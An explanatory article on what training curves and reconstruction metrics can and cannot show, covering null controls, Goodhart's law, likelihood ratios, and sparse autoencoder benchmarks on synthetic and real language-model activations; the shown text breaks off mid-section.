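# What training curves can and cannot tell researchers about whether a method works

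## What a training curve records and what would show that a method works

A training curve is a plot of some quantity logged at intervals while a machine-learning model learns. The horizontal axis shows the number of training steps, or the amount of data or computing power used so far. The vertical axis usually shows the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Almost everyone who trains models watches these curves, partly because the program has to compute the loss anyway and the first points appear long before anyone can test a finished model. Researchers tend to read a smoothly falling curve as a sign that their method works. This is sometimes justified, depending on what "works" means and how often a method that doesn't work would have produced the same curve.

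### How a curve is made

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the network examples in groups called batches. For each batch, the program computes the network's outputs and measures how far they are from the right answers as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and a procedure called the optimizer moves every parameter slightly in that direction. Processing one batch this way is called a step. The training curve is a record of the loss at every step, or at every tenth step.

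For a language model, the usual loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of 0. A model that gives equal probability to *n* options has a loss of ln *n*, which is 2.30 for ten options and about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A classifier trained from scratch should start at about this loss, and Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) recommends checking that it does, using a simple model, before building anything ambitious.

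A sample configuration in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to training language models, uses about 1.5 million tokens per batch and runs for 20,000 steps, or about 30 billion tokens in total. Smaller experiments may use only a few dozen examples per batch, and the loss then jumps from step to step because some batches are harder than others. Plotting tools smooth out these jumps by replacing each point with an average of its recent neighbours. Smoothing makes a trend easier to see, but it can also hide a short spike. Karpathy advises against relying on it for test losses and recommends running the whole test set each time and plotting that result.

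A model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything that applies to new ones. Researchers therefore run a held-out test, which measures the model on data kept out of training. Many plots show both the training loss and the held-out loss. In the textbook reading, given in Wang's lesson *Learning Curves*, a low training loss with a high held-out loss means overfitting, where the model has fitted peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to other data.

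People log other measures besides loss. Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss but moves in jumps, because a small gain in confidence may leave the model's final answer unchanged, as Hugging Face explains in its course documentation. The size of the gradient gives early warning of instability. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own behaviour, the main curve is the reward. People who train sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's internal activity from a few active units at a time, also track sparsity, or how few units are active.

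### Three claims that one curve gets credit for

Researchers use a good training curve to support three claims, often without separating them. The first is that the optimizer is reducing its objective, and the second is that the result holds on new data. The third, usually the one people care about, is that the method achieves its target, meaning what the researcher wanted from it.

The training loss is direct, but limited, evidence for the claim about the optimizer. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. They point out that a falling loss shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, but not whether those are the right tokens or whether the program loaded the right model. They found 61 problems across three software frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run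 raised no error and the loss fell. In one case, the loading code had swapped the rows and columns of a set of weight matrices, and checks on their shape missed the mistake because the matrices were square. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than random guessing (even a vocabulary of a million tokens would give only 13.8). The loss still fell, and the run passed the system's convergence checks, which judge whether training is stable and ignore how high the loss is. Someone who checked the loss values might have caught this fault, but nobody could have found another one that way, because the curve looked normal even though the software left the token that ends a reply out of the loss and the model never trained on when to stop.

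A training curve does not show whether a result holds on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels had no connection to the pictures. An Inception network, with its settings unchanged, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. The loss took longer to start falling than it did with true labels, then dropped quickly. On test images the network scored 9.78%, about what guessing gives. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, but it scored 85.75% on test images. Researchers therefore could not tell from the end of the training curve whether a network had learned to recognise objects or had memorized random labels, but they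 could tell from its accuracy on held-out images.

The random-label run is an example of a null control: a run or model in which the claimed effect cannot be present, scored in the same way as the real one. (Memorization is less of a worry in the early training of language models, where the model often meets each passage only once and every batch is in effect new.)

A held-out test doesn't settle whether a method achieves its target, because it normally applies the same measure to different data. If that measure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target, a model can do well on it across all the data and still miss the target. Hugging Face gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which reaches a lower loss than one trained on general web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict. The lower loss doesn't make it the more capable model.

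*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a cleaner case. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity, to detect whether a film review was positive or negative from the activity of BERT, an older language model. On sentences they had not trained on, the probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then did the same with 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the real model did better than the random copies by a statistically reliable amount, although the later layers tended to do better. The probes' accuracy carried over to new sentences, but it wasn't good evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, because much of the information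 the probes used is still present after passing through random layers. When the researchers tested parts of speech instead of sentiment, the real model's middle layers did clearly better than their random counterparts.

The two null controls differ because a control built for one claim may be useless for another. Random labels test whether a fit to the training data is evidence of performance on new data, and random weights test whether a decodable property comes from what the network learned.

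### What happens when training pushes on a proxy

A proxy can track a goal well until someone starts optimizing the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) observes that deep learning meets the law's condition by definition, since training consists of optimizing a measure.

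According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimizing a proxy usually improves performance on the true objective at first, but past a certain point, further optimization makes that performance worse. A reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, is such a proxy.

How much harm comes from optimizing a proxy depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is how good an option really is, *M* is its measured score and *ξ* is the error. Optimizing means picking options with very high *M*, and an option can score that high because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. If the errors follow a normal distribution, enormous errors are so rare that Goodhart's law stays very weak. If the errors instead follow a power law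 with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes. The highest scores then come mostly from large errors, and *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the top scorers. This analysis assumes that *G* and *ξ* are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the result when both goal and error have thin tails, and for thick-tailed errors they constructed an example in which overoptimization occurs.

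A curve of the proxy plots only *M*. It can rise in the same way in either case, so researchers need to measure *G* separately to tell which case they are in.

### How much a curve should change anyone's mind

The standard measure of how strongly a training curve supports a method is the probability of seeing the curve if the method works, divided by the probability of seeing it if the method fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this the likelihood ratio. For a positive result on a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so even an impressive curve is no evidence either way.

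Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 30% of new methods of some kind work, that the loss falls in 95% of the successes, and that it also falls in 90% of the failures. Out of 1,000 methods, 300 work and 285 of those show a falling loss; 700 fail and 630 of those show one too. Of the 915 methods with a falling loss, 285 work, or about 31%. The curve has moved belief from 0.30 to 0.31. Now suppose there is a check that 80% of successes pass and only 10% of failures do. It passes 240 working methods and 70 failing ones, so a pass raises belief to about 0.77. In ratios:

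| Observation | If the method works | If it fails | Ratio | Belief, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| Loss does not fall | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Method passes the check | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.77 |

The check is much stronger evidence than a falling loss, even though working methods pass it less often than they show a falling loss. Nearly all the difference comes from the "if it fails" column, which people forget to fill in. Researchers know what the curves of their successes look like, but most have a much vaguer idea of what failures look like because researchers seldom write them up.

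Null controls are the most direct way to estimate it. On random labels, Zhang and colleagues' Inception network was certain to fail on new images, yet its training loss still went to zero, so the ratio for the claim about new data is close to 1. There are some rough figures for software faults. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems that Wen and colleagues found were in runs that passed the convergence checks. In *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding bugs in training spread over many processors, the loss curves of a correct run and one with a silent bug took 4,000 iterations, more than six hours, to differ by 3%. Tests that examine a run's internal variables can do much better. According to *torchtest2* (2026), *TrainCheck*, which compares those variables with rules inferred from known-good runs, caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one iteration. A faulty run would then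 have about a 10% chance of passing, as with the invented check, though the full ratio also depends on the rate of false alarms on healthy runs.

A training run also depends on random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Running the same method with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance, and a difference between two curves means little unless it exceeds that variation. Some variation remains even when the seed is fixed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which identical runs with fixed seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points. When the measured variation is very small, even a small gap can be strong evidence. In one case, a model's training resumed from a saved checkpoint, and its loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%. This might have been attributed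 to chance, but repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. The cause was a step counter that the software had failed to restore.

### What a falling loss does establish, and a flat one

The loss curve is still useful. A sustained fall shows that gradients are reaching at least some of the parameters, that the step size is tolerable and that the model is fitting whatever data the program gives it. Many things can go wrong before a run gets that far, and the curve does reveal the obvious failures. Of the 21 problems that Wen and colleagues' convergence checks found first, most involved runs that stopped, stalled or blew up.

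A loss that never falls is more informative than one that does, as the middle row of the table suggests. Modern networks can fit almost any training data, even with random labels, so when one cannot, the most likely cause is a fault in the set-up. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) traces a flat curve to an unsuitable loss function or a learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) that is too low, and a rising curve to a learning rate that is too high or a faulty gradient. For a sudden jump, Google's machine-learning course suggests checking the data for invalid numbers or a burst of outliers. Karpathy recommends a simpler test that takes very little compute, which is to train on as few as two examples until the loss reaches its minimum. If the loss doesn't reach it, there is a bug.

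A network can fail to converge even when nothing is broken. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet, another image network, failed to converge on random labels once they added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The penalty was too strong for a task that only memorization could solve.

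## Sparse autoencoders on data with known features: good reconstruction, wrong features

Each layer of a language model turns a token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 entries. Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts an activation represents, but they can't learn much from single entries, because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and uses more directions than there are dimensions by having them overlap slightly. On this view, the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Researchers call these directions features, and they train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover them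 from activations without labels.

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found them. Some therefore train SAEs on artificial activations, which they make by choosing feature directions and adding up a few at a time. They then compare the features the SAE learned with the directions they chose. In these tests, SAEs often reconstruct the data fairly well with mostly wrong features, and under some settings the right features would reconstruct it worse than the learned ones.

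### The loss and the dashboard

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a list *a* of latent values, most of them zero, and a decoder, which turns *a* back into an approximation *x̂*. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use, with the symbols simplified:

*a* = σ(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Da* + *b*

*E* and *D* are matrices of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of offsets called biases, and σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Each latent has its own column of *D*, which is a direction in activation space. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the hope is that each one matches one feature. Training reduces the loss

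*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS* + *αA*.

The first term is the reconstruction error. *S* is a penalty on activity, such as the sum of the latents' values, and *λ* sets its strength. *A* is an optional term that revives dead latents, which have stopped firing. Some designs drop *S* and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the *k* largest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so *k* is an average and a single input can use more or fewer. JumpReLU keeps a penalty and learns a firing threshold for each latent.

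People who train SAEs usually watch the mean squared error (the average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²), L0 (the average number of latents that fire on an input) and explained variance. The last of these is

1 − E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − E[*x*]‖²,

where E means an average over the data. It is 0 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average activation, and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The true features appear in none of these formulas.

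Researchers may also learn nothing about training from a flat L0 curve. In a TopK SAE, the architecture sets L0 to *k* from the first step, whether or not the SAE learns anything, so the likelihood ratio for that curve is 1. BatchTopK fixes the batch average in the same way. With a sparsity penalty, L0 can move, and the curve shows whether the balance between sparsity and reconstruction has settled. Even then, the software may hold L0 steady. For *SynthSAEBench*, their benchmark of artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) wrote a controller that adjusts *λ* during training until L0 reaches a chosen value, so a flat line mostly shows that the controller works.

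Reconstruction error is at least a very clean signal. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and scored each at 28 checkpoints. Reconstruction error separated the four more clearly, and with less jitter, than any of the benchmark scores meant to measure quality. But Chanin points out that an arbitrary, repeatable function of the latents would pass a test of steadiness too.

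### A wrong dictionary with no error

In a simple example, f0 and f1 are perpendicular unit vectors. Half the inputs are f0 alone and half are f0 + f1. The SAE has two latents and no biases. On each input, only the latent whose direction fits best fires, and the reconstruction is the input's projection onto that direction.

With the correct dictionary, {f0, f1}, the SAE reconstructs f0 perfectly. On f0 + f1 it can output f0 or f1 but not both, so it misses a vector of length 1 and the squared error is 1. The average over all inputs is 0.5.

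The error on f0 and on f0 + f1 is also 0 if the diagonal, (f0 + f1)/√2, replaces f1. On the input f0, the f0 latent has the larger projection (1 against 0.71), so it fires and reconstructs the input exactly. On f0 + f1, the projection onto the diagonal is √2, so the reconstruction is √2 × (f0 + f1)/√2 = f0 + f1.

| Dictionary | Error on f0 | Error on f0 + f1 | Mean squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
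| {f0, f1} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {f0, (f0 + f1)/√2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training lowers the error, so it leads to the second dictionary, and anyone comparing the two loss curves would pick that one too.

The diagonal latent fires exactly when f1 is present, but its direction has a cosine similarity to f1 of only 0.71 (1 would mean the same direction). Someone who used it to add f1 to a model's activations would add f0 as well. The other latent's direction is exactly f0, but it fails to fire on half of the inputs that contain f0. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, argues that the usual test of recovery, cosine similarity between true and learned directions, conflates whether a latent fires on the right inputs with whether its direction is correct.

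The example is a little artificial. Because f0 is present in every input, a bias equal to f0 would have rescued the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a more general argument. (Their two-feature theorem includes a case with the same proportions as above, where mixing cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.25 rather than to 0, because they hold one latent at f1 and vary only the other.)

Their second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features, for a TopK SAE without biases whose encoder and decoder share weights. Suppose that on some inputs features *i* and *j* are both active, but TopK keeps latent *i* and not latent *j*. Tilting latent *i*'s direction towards feature *j* by a small amount *ε* lowers the squared error on those inputs by about 2*ε* times the product of the two features' strengths. On all other inputs the error rises by at most an amount proportional to *ε*²,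 so for small enough *ε* the tilt lowers the average error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the loss, and gradient descent started there would move away from it.

They saw this happen in a model with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. They initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary, set its L0 to 1.8 and trained it. When one feature, f0, tended to fire together with the other four, the latents for those four each gained a positive component of f0. When f0 tended to fire without them, the component was negative. On real text, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

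When the features were uncorrelated, the trained SAEs did not mix them, which the theorem does not predict. Feature strengths in the proof are positive, so the slope always favours a positive tilt, whether or not the features are correlated. The mismatch probably arises because the trained SAEs had biases, which the theorem leaves out. A bias can absorb a feature's average contribution, and the remaining gain from mixing then depends on correlation. The proof is therefore good evidence that a limit below the true L0 creates pressure to mix features, but the experiments are better evidence of what the mixtures look like.

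### Fifty features and an L0 of 5

The larger experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features' activations were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 were active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. At 18, many latents were right, but others were mixtures of features. At 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for frequent features were the worst.

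They then built an SAE by hand from the true features, limited it to an L0 of 5 and scored it on 100,000 samples. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. The optimizer had worked correctly, and a held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because the same mixtures also lower the error on new samples from the same source. An earlier blog post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, reports the same reversal when the limit is only one too low. With 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, the correct SAE limited to an L0 of 4 had an error of 0.53, against 0.42 for the trained one.

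Researchers typically compare SAE designs using a sparsity–reconstruction plot, which shows L0 on one axis and reconstruction error on the other, with a line for each design. They prefer the design with the lower line. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for their 50 features, the trained SAEs had lower error than the hand-built correct one wherever L0 was below 11. In that range, the plot would lead researchers to reject a training method that recovered the features perfectly.

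Starting with a low L0 and raising it later can still leave an SAE with wrong features. They tested this by moving L0 in a straight line to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and keeping it there for the last 5,000. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones, probably because it had settled into a local minimum. Both runs finished with an L0 of 11, so a researcher could not have told them apart by their final L0.

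### A measure that finds the right L0

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions will point partly the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to look for mixing without knowing the features. They average the absolute cosine similarity between latent directions over all pairs of latents. In the two-latent example, this average is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.71 for the wrong one. More generally, if latents *i* and *j* contain amounts *γᵢ* and *γⱼ* of a shared feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is *γᵢγⱼ*, so any such mixing raises the average.

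To use it, a researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest average. With the 50 features, the minimum came at the true L0 of 11. It was still close to 11 when the researchers squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which made them overlap.

Results on language models were less tidy. The curve had a clear minimum for Llama-3.2-1b, but for one layer of Gemma-2-2b it had a long, shallow floor, and the bend just before the average rose sharply at low L0 was more useful. In both models the bend was at an L0 of about 200. The SAEs also did best there at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can classify text by some property. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if this is right, many of them have mixed features.

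The measure is a proxy, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it more for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the exact optimum. A low value alone proves little, because an untrained decoder would also look nearly free of mixing. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.017.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Setting L0 correctly may not be enough to recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and no correlations between them. They trained four SAE designs on this data, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match it: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which is also trained to reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of its latents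 alone.

In one version of the data, every feature was equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other version, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they probably do in real data. The most frequent features fired on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%.

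The features that the SAEs recovered were mostly the frequent ones, because a feature adds to the average error only when it fires. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, missing the most frequent feature adds around 20,000 times as much error as missing the rarest. The most frequent 7–9% of features produce between 50% and 60% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% produce nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. That may be fine for some purposes, but it is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous behaviour that seldom appears in the training data.

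Differences in frequency can't explain the failure on equally frequent features. The more likely problem there is that more than one dictionary can reconstruct the data well. With 32 times as many directions as dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions can add up to nearly the same vector. Korznikov and colleagues note that we should expect this from the classical theory of dictionary learning.

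Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did so much better because a strict limit on every input leaves the optimizer less room to find alternative solutions than a limit on the average. That fits the main difference between TopK and BatchTopK, but they did not test the explanation separately. The result is also evidence against the assumption in *Sparse but Wrong* that its findings on BatchTopK would hold for TopK because the designs are so similar. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2b, where SAEs with partly random, frozen weights scored close to the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artifact of the simple data.

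### A more realistic benchmark

Independent features are a weakness of that test, since real concepts come in related groups and tend to appear together. SynthSAEBench is meant to resemble real activations more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most features belong to trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and there are also weaker random correlations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, arguing that a real model always has more features than an SAE has latents.

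The researchers scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature, using F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, but poor explained variance. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974, so the data contained enough information to detect the features more accurately. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, had the best explained variance but poor features. When the researchers made the features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions, its explained variance rose while its F1 and its match to the true directions fell; the other designs' explained variance fell. A better reconstruction curve for Matching Pursuit was therefore a sign that it was fitting accidental overlaps.

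Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark. They measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent. Unrelated random directions would score about 0.14.

| Design | Explained variance at L0 = 20 | Explained variance at L0 = 100 | Average similarity to true features at L0 = 20 | Average similarity to true features at L0 = 100 |
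|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

They read this as confirming their earlier result, and it does show that an SAE can have a high explained variance, here 0.89, while half its features are wrong. But explained variance was still useful for comparing the SAEs. Ranking the eight by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Within this group, choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would also have meant choosing the one with the best features.

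Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got a different result, and Matryoshka is best in one paper and worst in the other. The researchers trained their SAEs and measured recovery differently, which may explain these differences. For now it seems that reconstruction is sometimes a fair guide to which SAE is better, but that nobody can tell when from the curve alone.

### How much this says about real models

Results on artificial data matter because it should be the easy case. SAEs assume that features are directions that add up, and in artificial data this is true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, meaning that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns already seen in real SAEs, including Matryoshka's good probing scores despite poor reconstruction. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*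 (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by theory, finding that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features in full unless those features are extremely sparse.

The argument works only if the artificial data is no harder than real data, which is doubtful for the 3,200-feature test. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because real features are correlated. They chose 32 latents per dimension to match real SAEs, but the overlap between random directions depends mainly on the number of dimensions and hardly at all on that ratio. In SynthSAEBench, a typical feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. By the same formula, 3,200 features in 100 dimensions give about 0.36. The features in that test therefore overlap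 much more than a real model's are likely to, so 7–9% isn't a reliable estimate of what SAEs recover from language models. The SynthSAEBench results are the better guide, and they show higher recovery, though it is still far from complete.

Artificial data could also be easier than real data, or just different from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and that they may have missed other phenomena. Earlier work found that some features are not single directions, such as concepts that language models lay out in a circle. A 2024 post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, raises a more basic doubt. Its author accepts that SAEs recover features in toy models, but wants a real model's features to be a property of its weights, recognisable without the full dataset,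 and isn't certain that what SAEs find meets that standard.

Still, low reconstruction error does not prove that an SAE has learned the correct features. The 50-feature experiment is a counterexample under mild conditions. Its features were perpendicular, it had as many latents as features, and its L0 was simply too low. It is uncertain how often this happens in real SAEs.

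## Sparse autoencoders on real language models: how random baselines score

Researchers don't have a list of a real language model's features, so they rely on indirect measures of an SAE's quality, such as how well another model can describe what makes a latent fire. These measures need null controls because, if an SAE that can't have found the model's features scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is weak evidence that the trained one has found them.

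Some researchers build the control by fixing part of the SAE at random values and training the rest on an ordinary language model. Others train an ordinary SAE on a language model whose weights are random. Both controls score surprisingly well on several standard measures, though ordinary SAEs trained on ordinary language models usually score higher.

### A curve that levelled off early

When Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160, explained variance levelled off at 0.80 after 5% of training (about 25 million of 500 million tokens) and ended at only 0.86. At 10% of training, explained variance was 0.82, yet most of the decoder's directions had barely moved from their random starting values, with cosine similarities to those values still concentrated near 0.8.

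The SAE's directions, which were supposed to match the model's features, were still largely random when the training curve made it look as if most of the learning was done. Korznikov and colleagues suspect lazy training, in which a network lowers its loss through many tiny adjustments without learning substantially new directions. This is plausible for an SAE with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, since the encoder has so many random directions to combine.

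They report the directions only at 5% and 10% of training, so the directions may have moved a good deal later, while the curve was nearly flat. When they forced an SAE's directions to stay near their starting values, it reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for an unconstrained one. So the last few points of explained variance probably required larger changes to the directions.

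### Three SAEs with random parts

To test how well an SAE can do with random parts, researchers trained three restricted versions on two layers of Gemma-2-2b and one of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions stay random and training adjusts only the encoder. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. In the frozen-encoder version, each latent responds to a random direction in the input, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

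They used three measures besides explained variance. One is automated interpretability, in which a language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model then gets the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the second model's accuracy, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

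The sparse probing test trains a classifier on the single latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without a property such as positive sentiment. A variant uses the top five latents.

The causal editing test, called RAVEL, replaces some of the latent values at one word with those from another. After copying values from "Tokyo" into "Paris", for example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the chosen fact but would leave the others alone.

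These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12: trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
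| Llama, layer 16: trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |
| Guessing, or an edit that does nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen baselines match trained SAEs. They report scores of 0.79 for the baselines against 0.85 for the trained SAEs on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But each comparison uses whichever baseline did best on that measure. The probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the other three from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did this well on all four measures. The fully frozen versions reconstructed activations much less well, and only about 30% of latents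 in the frozen-encoder SAE had an interpretability score above 0.7. On Llama, editing with even the trained SAE worked little better than doing nothing, so the similar editing scores on that model aren't very informative.

Their significance tests also favour the trained SAEs. They compared trained SAEs with five frozen variants across two designs and three layers, giving 30 comparisons per measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing. In editing, it was significantly better than the fully frozen variants in 20 of 24 comparisons, but in none of the six with the soft-frozen decoder. With only three seeds, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

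Probing with one latent is also noisy. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. With one latent, this threshold was 0.035, which is more than the 0.029 gap between Gemma's trained SAE and its frozen-decoder baseline. With five latents, the threshold was 0.012 and the trained SAE led by 0.052, so the five-latent test is better at detecting what training added.

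### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The best evidence that random directions are enough for an SAE to score well comes from the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters whether that decoder's directions really are random. A latent can reach a feature only if its starting direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any latent being able to reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They take this as formal evidence that an SAE can score well without learning meaningful directions.

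This is too strong, because the calculation rules out an exact match but still lets a latent turn a long way towards a feature. A latent that starts perpendicular to the feature can turn towards it until its similarity to its starting direction is 0.8. Its similarity to the feature is then √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, far above the typical value of about 0.02 for random directions. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal about the true features, so it isn't a proper null control for the claim that SAEs learn them.

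Tighter limits leave less room for this. If latents must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting directions, one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of only 0.31 to that feature. Under this limit, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.659 to 0.637. When directions were drawn the same way but frozen, the editing score dropped to 0.562. Small learned tilts seem to account for most of the editing score, so doing well on this test requires learning but may not require large movements.

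### Randomizing the language model instead

In the frozen-SAE experiments, the language model had been trained normally, so its activations reflected what it had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed that learning. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of the originals in each matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomized the rest. They also used the models as they were before any training.

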